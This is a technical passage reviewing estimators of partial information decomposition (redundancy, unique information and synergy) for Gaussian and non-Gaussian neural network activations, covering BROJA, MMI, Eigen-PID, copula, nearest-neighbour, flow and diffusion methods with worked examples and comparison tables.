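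When the target M is one-dimensional, the information a Gaussian source carries about M depends only on how much variance remains in M once the source is known, so one of two sources is always at least as informative as the other. Suppose Y leaves less variance than X. Adding noise to a suitable linear function of Y then gives a substitute for X that has the same joint distribution with M as X does, but adds no information about M for an observer who already has Y. BROJA's union information is the smallest joint information the sources can have about M when each source's joint distribution with M is held fixed, and it can't be less than I(M;Y). The substitute reaches that limit, so the union information is I(M;Y), X has no unique information, and the redundancy is I(M;X).

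Suppose both sources are single numbers, and M has correlation a with X and c with Y, where c is larger in absolute value. The rearrangement sets the correlation between X and Y to a/c, which makes X a noisier version of Y. X then has no unique information under BROJA. The other measures in the class must also give zero, because BROJA gives the largest unique information that any measure in the class allows.

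One consequence is that redundancy doesn't depend on the correlation b between the sources, whereas synergy does:

Syn = ½ log₂[(1 − b²)(1 − c²) / (1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc)].

With a = c = 0.5, redundancy is 0.21 bits for every possible b, so two strongly correlated units can have the same redundancy about a target as two uncorrelated ones. Synergy falls as b increases, from 1.08 bits at b = −0.4 to 0.29 bits at b = 0 and 0.08 bits at b = 0.5.

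A purely linear system can have synergy even when the sources are uncorrelated, because information depends on the logarithm of the variance. When b = 0, each source alone removes 25% of the target's variance and together they remove 50%, so their effects on the variance simply add. But reducing the variance from 100% to 75% gives 0.21 bits, while reducing it from 75% to 50% gives 0.29 bits. Barrett suggests that the reduction in variance might be a better measure of information for Gaussian variables, although unlike mutual information it is not symmetric. A small positive synergy in a Gaussian PID can thus come from two independent readings of the same quantity, without anything resembling the exclusive-or.

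### Searching for the least informative coupling

The argument fails when the target is a vector, as Barrett pointed out. X may leave less uncertainty about one component of M while Y leaves less about another. Neither source can then imitate the other, and both can have unique information. Venkatesh and Schamberg (2021), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Deficiency for Multivariate Gaussians*, confirmed that the result does not hold in general and identified the Gaussian systems for which the simple formula still holds. For the rest, they approximated a different measure, based on how far each source is from being able to imitate the other.

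Vector targets are common in research on networks, such as the next-layer targets of Proca and colleagues and the two-head targets in Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' attention-head study. With vector targets, the choice between MMI and BROJA matters even if the activations are perfectly Gaussian.

Calculating BROJA requires searching over couplings, which are joint distributions that preserve how each source relates to the target. For continuous variables, the set of couplings is enormous. In 2023, Venkatesh and colleagues made the search manageable by considering only jointly Gaussian couplings. The only free entries in the covariance matrix are then the covariances between the sources X and Y. If each source has 100 units, there are 10,000 of these covariances to choose.

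Each source can be treated as a noisy reading of the target, X = H_X M + N_X and Y = H_Y M + N_Y, where H_X and H_Y are matrices of gains. The search fixes the gains and the amount of noise in each source, and finds the correlation between the two sources' noise that makes the pair least informative. For example, suppose X = 2M + N_X and Y = M + N_Y, where M is a scalar and M, N_X and N_Y each have variance 1. If the noises are independent, the joint information is 1.29 bits. It falls to 1.16 bits at a noise correlation of 0.5 and rises to 1.53 bits at 0.9. X alone provides 1.16 bits, and the pair can't provide less than that, so the union information is 1.16 bits.

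Their program, which later papers call Tilde-PID, uses projected gradient descent. At each step it changes the noise correlations in a direction that lowers the joint information. If the result isn't a valid covariance matrix, the program replaces it with a nearby valid one. It stops once 20 consecutive steps have changed the objective by less than a millionth, or after 10,000 steps.

Because the search left out non-Gaussian couplings, it might miss a lower minimum. Its result was therefore guaranteed only to be an upper bound on the union information and on each source's unique information, and a lower bound on redundancy and synergy. Venkatesh and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the best coupling is always Gaussian when the variables are Gaussian.

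Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) proved the conjecture in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*. Their proof replaces any coupling with the Gaussian distribution that has the same means and covariances. Each source–target pair was already Gaussian, so the replacement leaves it unchanged and is also a valid coupling. The remaining step is to show that the replacement is no more informative about M than the original.

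In the original coupling, the best prediction of M from the two sources may be nonlinear. Its errors are therefore no larger than those of the best linear prediction, which is the best available in the Gaussian replacement. Among error distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy, so the replacement leaves at least as much uncertainty about M as the original. This means no non-Gaussian coupling can do better than the best Gaussian one, and the earlier bound is exact. (The published proof writes the comparison of prediction errors as an equality, but the inequality is sufficient.)

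Zhao and colleagues also wrote Thin-PID, a faster program that minimises the same quantity. Tilde-PID decomposes a matrix covering both sources at every step, while Thin-PID works on the smaller block of correlations between them. In their timings, Thin-PID was more than ten times as fast when the smaller source had over 100 dimensions. It was also more accurate on two-dimensional test systems, with errors below 10⁻¹² bits, compared with more than 10⁻⁸ for Tilde-PID.

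### The closed form

*Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (Sheelo, Golan and Pakman, 2026) removed the need for a search. Its method, Eigen-PID, compares the sources one direction (a weighted sum of the target's components) at a time.

The calculation starts from Γ_X and Γ_Y, the covariance matrices of the errors that remain after observing X or Y. For a direction with weights v, X leaves a variance of vᵀΓ_X v and Y leaves vᵀΓ_Y v. The next step is to solve

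Γ_Y v = λ Γ_X v.

This is a generalized eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves directly. It has as many solutions as the target has dimensions. Each gives a direction v and a number λ, which is the variance that Y leaves in that direction divided by the variance that X leaves. X is the better source in that direction if λ is above 1, and Y is better if λ is below 1.

These directions have a useful property. Errors along different directions are uncorrelated, both when one predicts M from X and when one predicts it from Y. One can therefore treat each direction separately. Scale each so that X leaves a variance of 1, which means that Y leaves λ. Then keep the smaller of the two, min(1, λ), and convert back to the original coordinates. The result is a matrix Γ\* with determinant

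det Γ\* = det Γ_X × Π min(1, λᵢ),

where Π means the product over all directions. Γ\* describes the errors of an imaginary observer who has the better source in every direction. The union information is the information that this observer has:

Union = ½ log₂(det Σ_M / det Γ\*).

The four parts follow by subtraction:

Unq(X) = ½ Σ max(0, log₂ λᵢ)

Unq(Y) = ½ Σ max(0, −log₂ λᵢ)

Red = ½ log₂[det Σ_M det Γ\* / (det Γ_X det Γ_Y)]

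Syn = ½ log₂(det Γ\* / det Γ_XY)

Directions in which X is the better source contribute to X's unique information, and those in which Y is better contribute to Y's. A direction with λ = 1 contributes to neither. Only the synergy formula contains Γ_XY, so only synergy depends on how the sources relate to each other.

The proof must show that no coupling has less joint information than this formula gives, and that some coupling has exactly this much. For the lower bound, take any coupling, Gaussian or not, and consider the errors in the best prediction of M from both sources. A second source can't make the best prediction worse, so in every direction the error variance is no larger than when predicting from X alone or from Y alone. In the scaled coordinates, each diagonal entry of the error covariance matrix is therefore at most min(1, λᵢ). By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant of a covariance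 matrix is at most the product of its diagonal entries, so the determinant here, converted back to the original coordinates, is at most det Γ\*. A Gaussian has the greatest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance, so the joint information is at least ½ log₂(det Σ_M / det Γ\*).

To show that a coupling reaches this limit, Sheelo and colleagues construct the imaginary observer's reading Z\*, a noisy linear function of M whose errors have covariance Γ\*. Z\* is at least as precise as either X or Y in every direction, so a linear function of Z\* with added noise can reproduce how either variable relates to M. Making copies of both variables this way, with separate noise for each, gives a valid coupling. The copies get all their information about M from Z\*, so their joint information about M is at most that of Z\*. This equals the lower limit, so the limit is the minimum.

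The coupling in this construction is jointly Gaussian, and the lower bound holds for all couplings, so the argument also gives a second proof of the theorem that Gaussian couplings suffice.

Unique information also has an interpretation in cryptography. Suppose one person observes M, another observes X, and they want to agree on a secret key. The person with M may send a public message, which an eavesdropper who observes Y can also read. In 2011, in work unrelated to PID, Watanabe and Oohama derived how many secret bits per observation the two can obtain when the variables are Gaussian. Sheelo and colleagues show that Watanabe and Oohama's formula is identical to the one for Unq(X), which gives the Gaussian version a practical meaning that does not depend on intuitions about redundancy. For discrete variables, BROJA's unique information is known only to be an upper limit on the rate of secret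 bits.

### A two-dimensional example

Let M have two independent components, each with variance 1. X reads the first with a gain of 2 and the second with a gain of 1. Y reads the first with a gain of 1 and the second with a gain of √2. All the noise is independent and has variance 1.

A gain of g leaves a variance of 1/(1 + g²), so X leaves variances of 1/5 and 1/2, while Y leaves 1/2 and 1/3. The errors in the two components are uncorrelated, so the method can use the components themselves as its directions. The ratio of Y's variance to X's is λ = 2.5 for the first component and 0.667 for the second, so X leaves less variance in the first and Y leaves less in the second. Keeping the smaller variance for each component gives 1/5 and 1/3, with a product of 1/15, so the union information is ½ log₂ 15 = 1.953 bits.

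The unique information of X is ½ log₂ 2.5 = 0.661 bits and that of Y is ½ log₂ 1.5 = 0.292 bits. Redundancy is 1.661 + 1.292 − 1.953 = 1.000 bits. Given both sources, the remaining variances are 1/6 and 1/4, so the joint information is ½ log₂ 24 = 2.292 bits and the synergy is 2.292 − 1.953 = 0.339 bits.

For each component, the imaginary observer has the better of the two sources' gains, which in this case are 2 for the first and √2 for the second. Under the least informative coupling, the sources' noise has a correlation of 0.5 in the first component and 0.707 in the second.

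The table compares this with MMI, in bits. For each component alone, MMI and BROJA agree, as Barrett's result requires.

| Target and measure | I(M;X) | I(M;Y) | Joint | Redundancy | Unique to X | Unique to Y | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component, either measure | 1.161 | 0.500 | 1.292 | 0.500 | 0.661 | 0 | 0.132 |
| Second component, either measure | 0.500 | 0.792 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.292 | 0.208 |
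| Both components, BROJA | 1.661 | 1.292 | 2.292 | 1.000 | 0.661 | 0.292 | 0.339 |
| Both components, MMI | 1.661 | 1.292 | 2.292 | 1.292 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.632 |

The BROJA values for the whole system are the sums of the values for its components. MMI gives almost twice as much synergy, from the same covariance matrix and with no sampling error. The difference comes from Y's 0.292-bit advantage on the second component. Because Y's total is lower, MMI counts that advantage as redundancy, and synergy rises by the same amount.

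In general, MMI's redundancy and synergy both exceed BROJA's by exactly the smaller of BROJA's two unique informations. For Gaussian variables, the measures agree only if one source is at least as informative as the other in every direction, so that no λ is above 1 while another is below 1. This condition always holds for a one-dimensional target, which has only one λ, but it is demanding for a target with many dimensions.

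The choice of measure can reverse a trend. Suppose M again has two independent components of variance 1, but each source is now a single unit that responds to one direction in the plane, with a gain of √3 and independent noise. Each source then provides exactly 1 bit about M. The table gives the values in bits as the angle between the two directions grows.

| Angle | Joint | BROJA: redundancy | BROJA: unique, each | BROJA: synergy | MMI: redundancy | MMI: unique, each | MMI: synergy |
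|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.404 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.404 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.404 |
| 45° | 1.762 | 0.267 | 0.733 | 0.029 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.762 |
| 90° | 2.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

At 0°, the two units are noisy readings of the same quantity, and the measures agree. At 90°, the units read independent quantities, as in a Gaussian version of the system where each source copies a different bit. As the angle increases from 0° to 90°, synergy falls to zero under BROJA and more than doubles under MMI. If units point in increasingly different directions across the layers of a network, a researcher comparing those layers would report opposite trends in synergy depending on the measure.

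The 90° case also resembles two attention heads that never interact, each of which predicts only its own next value. The target in the attention-head study combines both heads' next values, so under MMI two heads could have high synergy without influencing each other. BROJA would assign such heads only unique information.

### Numerical checks

Because of additivity, one can test the programs on multidimensional systems by building a large system from small independent ones whose decompositions are known. Venkatesh and colleagues did this with a two-component system like the one above, except that Y's second gain was 3 and they varied X's first gain. Tilde-PID matched the sum of the components' values throughout, but MMI and the deficiency-based measure did not.

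They then joined two independent copies of the system and repeated this doubling until M, X and Y each had 128 dimensions. Every part should double each time, and it did, with absolute errors below 10⁻⁵ bits and relative errors below 10⁻⁶. This is good evidence that the search remains stable as the number of dimensions grows, but weaker evidence about realistic data, because the copies never interact, whereas the activations of a real layer are usually correlated.

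Sheelo and colleagues compared all three programs on the two-component system with gains of 1 and √2 for Y, varying X's first gain from 0 to 3. The values never differed by more than 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ bits. For a harder test, they used random gain matrices, which mix the target's components, with 10 dimensions for M and Y and up to 64 for X. They started Tilde-PID and Thin-PID at the coupling that Eigen-PID gives as optimal, and neither found an improvement beyond rounding error. Because the formula is proven, these comparisons mainly show that the code is correct and that the older programs had been finding the true minimum on such problems. Earlier results from Tilde-PID or Thin-PID should therefore not change much under Eigen-PID if the search converged.

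### Computing time and the data required

Eigen-PID's practical advantage is speed. With 1,000 dimensions each for M and Y and between 2 and 1,024 for X, it was up to about a thousand times faster than the older programs. On covariance matrices from human brain scans, with roughly 2,800 to 3,700 variables in total, one calculation took less than a second on average, compared with about 45 minutes for Thin-PID. The speed matters most for methods that repeat the decomposition many times, such as corrections for sampling bias.

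Eigen-PID's computing time still grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, so doubling the dimensions of M, X and Y makes the calculation take about eight times as long. But Eigen-PID does this work once, whereas the iterative programs repeat comparable matrix operations at every step. It also doesn't require choosing a starting point or a stopping rule.

All these formulas require positive definite covariance matrices, which means that no variable is an exact linear function of the others. A covariance matrix estimated from N samples can meet this condition only if N is larger than the number of variables. Redundancy and unique information use the covariance of the target M with each source separately, so N must exceed the dimensions of M plus those of the larger source. Synergy uses the covariance of M with both sources together, so N must exceed the dimensions of all three combined.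 If M, X and Y are layers of 1,000 units each, redundancy and unique information require more than 2,000 samples, and synergy requires more than 3,000. With fewer samples, a linear prediction can fit the target perfectly by chance, and the estimated information is infinite. Accurate estimates can require far more samples than these minimums. Sheelo and colleagues recommend reducing the number of dimensions or regularising the matrix, for example by adding a small constant to its diagonal.

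More samples don't help if the linear relationship is exact. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input has no variance, and two identical units in the same source make the source's covariance matrix impossible to invert. Removing the constant unit or one of the identical units solves the problem. The problem is more serious when the target is the weighted sums that a layer computes before applying its activation function, and X and Y are the two halves of the previous layer. Together, X and Y determine these sums exactly, so the synergy is infinite. Redundancy and unique information can still be finite, because each half alone leaves some uncertainty about the sums.

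Regularisation then gives a finite number that depends on the constant added. Tilde-PID and Thin-PID, for instance, add 10⁻⁷ to the diagonal of the sources' covariance matrix when they calculate the joint information. If one adds a small constant to the diagonal of the full covariance matrix, dividing that constant by ten adds about 1.7 bits of synergy for every dimension of the target. The constant sets the precision, as the width of a bin does, so the synergy reflects the researcher's choice.

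## Estimators for activations that are not Gaussian

A Gaussian PID depends only on covariances, so it misses any relationship in which the covariances are zero. Let X and Y be independent standard Gaussian variables, and let M be the sign of their product, which is 1 when X and Y have the same sign and −1 otherwise. As in the exclusive-or example, neither source alone gives any information about M, but together they determine it, so the joint information is 1 bit and all of it is synergy.

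The covariance between any two of the three variables is zero, so the Gaussian formulas estimate zero information however many samples are collected. Splitting each source into two bins at zero turns the system into the exclusive-or example and recovers the full bit. Recovering the full bit requires a bin boundary at zero. With three equal-population bins, the middle bin contains equal numbers of positive and negative values, so M is known only when both sources fall in outer bins. This happens 4/9 of the time, so the estimated synergy is 0.44 bits. Five bins give 0.64 bits, and any even number gives 1 bit.

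### Gaussian copulas and the Poisson test

The Gaussian copula estimator is a common remedy for activations that are not Gaussian. It replaces each value of a variable with its rank, then replaces the rank with the matching quantile of a standard Gaussian. Each variable is then Gaussian, and the estimator applies the Gaussian formulas to the new covariances. This works well when the only problem is the shape of the individual variables' distributions. If M = X³, for example, M and X have the same ranks, so the transformed variables are identical and the estimated mutual information is infinite, which is correct. The untransformed covariances gave 0.66 bits.

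Rank-transforming the variables doesn't help when M is the sign of the product of X and Y. M is independent of X alone and of Y alone, so its covariance with each stays at zero however one transforms the variables separately.

The problem also occurs when the target is continuous rather than two-valued. Replacing M with M|Z|, where Z is another independent standard Gaussian, makes all three variables exactly Gaussian. The joint distribution of every pair is also Gaussian, but the joint distribution of all three is not. X and Y still determine the sign of the target, and the joint information is still 1 bit. This version is useful for testing estimators that need a continuous target.

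Proca and colleagues used a Gaussian copula estimator for their networks trained on decision tasks, so their results would not include any synergy of this kind.

The Gaussian formulas can still do well on data that are plainly not Gaussian. Venkatesh and colleagues simulated spike counts with Poisson distributions, which allow only whole numbers, and their Gaussian values came close to the true values for the discrete distributions. The formulas' accuracy depends on whether the covariances reflect the relationships between the variables. If neurons fire more often when the target is larger, the covariances reflect much of the relationship. Checking whether each unit's activations follow a bell curve is a poor way to decide whether a Gaussian PID is safe, because it would reject the Poisson counts, where the method works, and accept the continuous sign example, where it fails completely.

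### Nearest neighbours and shared exclusions

Nearest-neighbour methods estimate probability from the distances between samples, without assuming a particular distribution. The standard version for mutual information is the KSG estimator, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. For each sample, it finds the distance to the kth nearest neighbour, where distance means the largest difference in any one variable. It then counts the samples within that distance in X alone (n_X) and in M alone (n_M). The estimate is

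I(M;X) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_X) + ψ(n_M)],

where N is the number of samples and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits.

Suppose N is 10,000, k is 4, and a typical sample has 50 others nearby in X and 50 nearby in M. If X and M were independent, about 50 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.25 samples would be nearby in both. The actual number is k = 4, which is 16 times that, so the information is roughly log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

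Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*, adapted this procedure to redundancy. Their measure is neither MMI nor BROJA. Imagine an observer who learns that X = x or Y = y, but not which of the two is true. The shared-exclusions redundancy is the average change in the log probability of the actual target value once the observer knows this. For continuous variables with densities f, the redundancy of one sample is

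log₂ { [f(m,x) + f(m,y)] / [f(m) (f(x) + f(y))] }.

To estimate the redundancy, Ehrlich and colleagues change the KSG search region so that a sample counts as a neighbour if it is close in M and in at least one source. The count n_X becomes the number of samples close in X or in Y, and the rest of the formula stays the same. Ordinary KSG estimates of the mutual informations then give the other three parts by subtraction.

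The next table compares the measure with BROJA on their four test systems, in bits. The sources are standard Gaussians, and the target has added noise with standard deviation 0.01 to keep the information finite. The BROJA values follow from the Gaussian formulas.

| Target | Shared exclusions: redundancy | Unique to X | Unique to Y | Synergy | BROJA: redundancy | Unique to X | Unique to Y | Synergy |
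|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, with Y identical to X | 6.644 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.644 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The pair (X, Y) | 6.644 | 0 | 0 | 6.644 | 0 | 6.644 | 6.644 | 0 |
| X, with Y independent | 5.525 | 1.119 | −5.525 | 5.525 | 0 | 6.644 | 0 | 0 |
| X + Y | 0.353 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 6.497 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 6.644 |

In the third system, Y is unrelated to the target, yet the measure gives 5.5 bits of redundancy and 5.5 bits of synergy, balanced by negative unique information. Ehrlich and colleagues interpret negative parts as misinformation, meaning that an observer with no memory of earlier samples would on average guess worse. A researcher who switched from a Gaussian BROJA program to this estimator could therefore find synergy where the earlier program had found none, even with Gaussian activations and unlimited samples.

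The discrete and continuous versions of shared exclusions also differ. In the continuous sign example, M is independent of each source, so the fraction inside the logarithm equals 1 everywhere, redundancy is zero and synergy is 1 bit. Binning each variable at zero loses no information about the sign of M, but it changes the result. Learning that "X = x or Y = y" now leaves three equally likely combinations of source bins, only one of which produces the actual target. The target's probability drops from 1/2 to 1/3, so redundancy is log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits and synergy falls to 0.415 bits.

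The continuous version depends on units too. Multiplying Y by a large number makes its density small, so X dominates the sums in the formula and the redundancy approaches I(M;X). Shrinking Y makes the redundancy approach I(M;Y). In the third system of the table, the redundancy could therefore be anything from 0 to 6.6 bits, depending on the scale of an irrelevant source. This matters for ReLU networks, where a unit's scale can change without affecting the output. Ehrlich and colleagues regard the choice of scale as unavoidable and suggest standardising the variables or replacing them with ranks, depending on what the variables represent.

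Sources with different numbers of units cause a related problem that standardising doesn't solve. The chance that a single unit falls within a small radius of a given value is proportional to the radius, but for a group of ten units it is proportional to the tenth power of the radius. As the sample grows and the radius shrinks, almost all the neighbours come from the single unit, and the estimated redundancy approaches that unit's mutual information with the target.

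On the four test systems, the estimates converged to the numerically calculated values as the sample grew, though more slowly for the pair and the sum. Ehrlich and colleagues recommend k between 2 and 4, because a larger k reduces variance but blurs fine detail. In their largest application, they used 100,000 samples from a simulated energy system to study how temperature, wind speed and time of day predict a building's exchange of power with the grid. With temperature and wind speed as the sources, synergy was 1.36 of 2.32 bits. Even this system had only three sources, each a single number, so it does not test how the estimator performs on whole layers.

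### Continuous activations with a discrete label

Classifiers have continuous activations and a discrete label, a case that Ehrlich and colleagues leave to future work. *Partial information decomposition for mixed discrete and continuous random variables* (Barà, Antonacci and colleagues, 2024) provides a nearest-neighbour estimator for this case, but it uses I_min, Williams and Beer's measure. With these tools, switching from a continuous target to a label therefore also means switching measures.

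For each sample, their method finds the distance to the kth nearest neighbour with the same label, then counts all samples within that distance, whatever their label. In the sign example, half the samples have each label. Away from the axes, all nearby samples share a label, so the total count is about k. If the labels were independent of X and Y, it would be about 2k, and this ratio of 2 gives 1 bit. The method then counts the samples within the same distance along X alone. Half of these have each label, as in the full dataset, so X alone provides no information. The same holds for Y, which leaves 1 bit of synergy.

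Barà and colleagues tested nearly this system, with uniform instead of Gaussian sources. They shifted the range of one source to change the balance between synergy and unique information. With 300 samples and k = 5, the estimates averaged over 100 simulations followed the true curves but had a visible bias, which was largest for the joint information and the synergy.

A rough calculation explains much of this bias. If both sources run from −0.5 to 0.5, the fifth neighbour with the same label is typically about 0.065 away. Roughly a quarter of the samples are closer than that to an axis, so their neighbourhoods include samples from the other side, which have the opposite label. These samples lower the estimated joint information and therefore the estimated synergy. A larger k or a smaller sample widens the neighbourhoods, and Barà and colleagues found that both increased the bias. The bias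 also grew with the number of sources, though they tested no more than three, each one-dimensional.

They also applied the method to data from 61 people, with whether the person was breathing in or out as the target and heart period and blood pressure as the sources. Under postural stress, the unique information from heart period fell and that from blood pressure rose, which matched known physiology.

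### Fitted copulas and variational optimisation

In *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables*, Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (2021) use copulas to estimate BROJA for continuous variables that are each a single number. A copula is the joint distribution of variables after each is replaced by its rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The researchers proved that every part of the BROJA decomposition depends only on the copula, so applying a strictly increasing function to any variable leaves the decomposition unchanged. Their copulas need not be Gaussian, unlike those in the rank method above.

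The procedure first fits one copula to M and X and another to M and Y, choosing the best fit for each from several families. BROJA holds these pairwise relationships fixed, so only the dependence between X and Y given M can vary. Pakman and colleagues model that dependence with a Gaussian copula and use a small neural network to compute its single correlation from M. They then train the network to minimise I(M;X|Y), and the minimum is the unique information of X.

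The minimisation involves an integral with no simple formula, so a second network approximates the distribution of M given both sources, which turns the objective into an upper bound. If the bound is loose or the optimiser stops early, the method overestimates unique information and underestimates redundancy and synergy. The joint information is estimated separately, from further fitted copulas, so a badly chosen copula family can distort synergy even if the optimisation is perfect.

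The continuous sign example shows how large that distortion can be. X and Y always have the same sign when M is positive and opposite signs when M is negative. A correlation that changes with M can capture part of this pattern. The best-fitting values are +0.64 and −0.64, which give −½ log₂(1 − 0.64²) ≈ 0.37 bits of synergy instead of 1, though a more flexible family could recover more.

The estimates closely matched Barrett's exact values for three Gaussian variables, but in that test Pakman and colleagues used only Gaussian copulas, the correct family for this case. They also ran the method on 3,000 samples from each of two three-neuron models in which the output is an exact function of two inputs. This makes the true joint information infinite, so the fitted copulas determine the finite value the method returns.

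Their application to trained networks is more informative because it compares the decomposition with neural responses that can be observed directly. They trained small recurrent networks, with five hidden neurons each, on a harder form of exclusive-or in which clusters of points around a circle alternate between two classes. The sources were pairs of hidden neurons and the target was the output one step later. Average synergy, redundancy and unique information all rose with the difficulty of the task, but networks trained in the same way differed in which component was larger. Some individual neurons responded to large parts of one class in networks with high unique information, but none did in networks with high synergy.

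Pakman and colleagues write that the method extends naturally to more dimensions, but they tested it only on one-dimensional variables. Venkatesh and colleagues warn that it could require too much computation for high-dimensional variables.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible functions with trainable parameters. Flow-PID, a method from Zhao and colleagues, trains one flow each for X, Y and M so that the pairs (X, M) and (Y, M) are as close as possible to jointly Gaussian. Thin-PID then decomposes the transformed variables. Invertible functions of each variable leave the BROJA parts unchanged, so an ideal transformation would give the right answer for the original data. Unlike a rank transform, a flow can mix the units within a source, so it can make curved relationships between units in a layer linear.

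Flow-PID can't fix the sign example, because a separate flow for each variable leaves independent variables independent. Every covariance remains zero, and the Gaussian calculation still gives no synergy. In the continuous version, the pairs are already Gaussian before training. Redundancy and unique information depend only on the pairs, so Flow-PID gets those right. Synergy also depends on the true joint information, which the pairs don't determine. One could estimate the joint information separately and subtract the union information, but the published algorithm uses Gaussian formulas throughout.

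Zhao and colleagues tested Flow-PID on Gaussian data that they had distorted by cubing X and taking cube roots of Y and M. The table gives some of the results, in bits. The "Gaussian" rows come from applying Tilde-PID directly to the covariances of the distorted data.

| Dimensions of X, Y, M | Method | Redundancy | Unique to X | Unique to Y | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | Truth | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
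| | Flow-PID | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| | Gaussian | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 100, 60, 2 | Truth | 5.71 | 1.01 | 0 | 0.57 |
| | Flow-PID | 4.34 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.25 |
| | Gaussian | 1.48 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.13 |
| 256, 256, 2 | Truth | 7.85 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| | Flow-PID | 3.79 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.36 |
| | Gaussian | 1.94 | 0 | 2.31 | 0.10 |

Flow-PID correctly identifies the largest part in all three cases, while the Gaussian calculation gives the wrong one each time. But Flow-PID's estimates of the amounts are too low. With 256 dimensions per source, it finds less than half of the total information and 40% of the synergy. In the largest test, with 512 dimensions per source, it finds 0.11 of the 0.19 bits of synergy.

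The distortions in this test also acted on each dimension separately. A Gaussian copula estimator would undo them exactly, with no training. The results therefore show that flows beat a Gaussian PID applied to the raw data, but not that they can handle distortions that a rank transform can't remove.

Flow-PID has a more serious problem on real datasets with yes-or-no targets. Its four parts can add up to more than 1 bit, the maximum entropy of such a target. They add up to 1.24 bits when the sources are an image and a question about it and the target is the answer, and to 1.88 bits when the task is to detect sarcasm from audio and text. The method's theory requires a continuous target, and no smooth invertible function can turn a two-valued target into a Gaussian one.

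Zhao and colleagues treat the larger totals as a strength, because an older method, BATCH, often found less than 0.5 bits on datasets where models reach over 75% accuracy. But for two equally common labels, 75% accuracy requires only 0.19 bits.

### Diffusion models for time series

*DIPHINE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2026) estimates mutual information with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise. For I(M;X), the network learns to remove varying amounts of Gaussian noise from M, sometimes with X as an extra input and sometimes without. X changes the network's predictions only if it has information about M. A weighted sum of the squared differences between the predictions with and without X, taken over all noise levels, gives the mutual information. With perfect training this works for any continuous distribution, including the sign example.

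DIPHINE applies the method to a two-part system that changes over time. The sources are the present values of both parts, and the targets are their next values. One network estimates all nine mutual informations between present and future, and an extension of MMI converts them into sixteen components. One of these is synergistic in the present and redundant in the future.

Even with better estimation, MMI still yields synergy between parts that never interact. If each part has 0.5 bits of information about its own next value and none about the other's, the extended measure gives 1 bit that is synergistic in both present and future, and four components of −0.5 bits each.

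Galeano Muñoz and colleagues proved that the component with synergy in both present and future depends on four or six of the nine estimates, while the component with redundancy in both depends on only one estimate. Errors therefore accumulate in the synergy component, which was consistently the least accurate in their experiments. They tested Gaussian systems with up to ten dimensions per part, using 100,000 time points. Their non-Gaussian tests had only one dimension per part and transformed each variable separately, so estimating from ranks would again have been enough.

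The next table compares the methods. The last column gives the synergy each method would estimate in the sign example with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. All the methods use the continuous version of the example except the estimator that needs a label.

| Estimator | Measure | Largest test with a known answer | Synergy in the sign example (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula | BROJA or MMI | not applicable | 0 |
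| Nearest neighbours, Ehrlich and colleagues | Shared exclusions | two single-number sources | 1 |
| Nearest neighbours, Barà and colleagues | I_min | three single-number sources | 1 |
| Fitted copulas, Pakman and colleagues | BROJA | two single-number sources | 0.37 |
| Flows, Zhao and colleagues | BROJA | 512 dimensions per source | 0 |
| Diffusion, Galeano Muñoz and colleagues | MMI | 10 dimensions per part | 1 |

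The flow method has been tested at by far the largest scale, but it misses what the Gaussian formulas miss. Most of the methods that can find the full bit have been checked against known answers only on data with a few dimensions.

### Accuracy in higher dimensions

Galeano Muñoz and colleagues also compared their diffusion method with KSG and several neural estimators on the same Gaussian systems. MINE trains a network to distinguish real source–target pairs from shuffled ones and uses how well it does so to compute a lower bound on the mutual information. InfoNCE trains a network to pick a source value's true partner from a batch of candidates. The table gives the average error in the mutual information estimates, converted to bits, with ranges over coupling strengths between the parts.

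| Estimator | 3 dimensions per part | 10 dimensions per part |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 0.02 | 0.14–0.25 |
| Diffusion | 0.02–0.03 | 0.10–0.16 |
| MINE | 0.05–0.07 | 0.63–1.02 |
| KSG | 0.11–0.17 | 1.65–2.53 |

KSG deteriorates in high dimensions because a point's nearest neighbours are no longer close to it. With two parts of ten dimensions each, relating the whole present state to the whole next state involves 40 dimensions. If 100,000 points were spread evenly over a 40-dimensional cube, a box large enough to hold four of them would span 78% of every side, compared with 0.6% in two dimensions. The nearest-neighbour PID estimators also rely on finding close neighbours, so they are unlikely to work on whole layers without a large reduction in the number of dimensions.

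InfoNCE was slightly more accurate than diffusion at three and five dimensions, but diffusion was more accurate at ten. All these systems were Gaussian, so the exact formulas would have handled them easily. The comparison measures how quickly each method degrades as dimensions are added, but not how well any of them would estimate a complicated non-Gaussian relationship between wide layers.

### The log N limit

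*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves that a lower bound on mutual information estimated from N samples can't exceed the order of log N if it holds with high confidence for every possible distribution.

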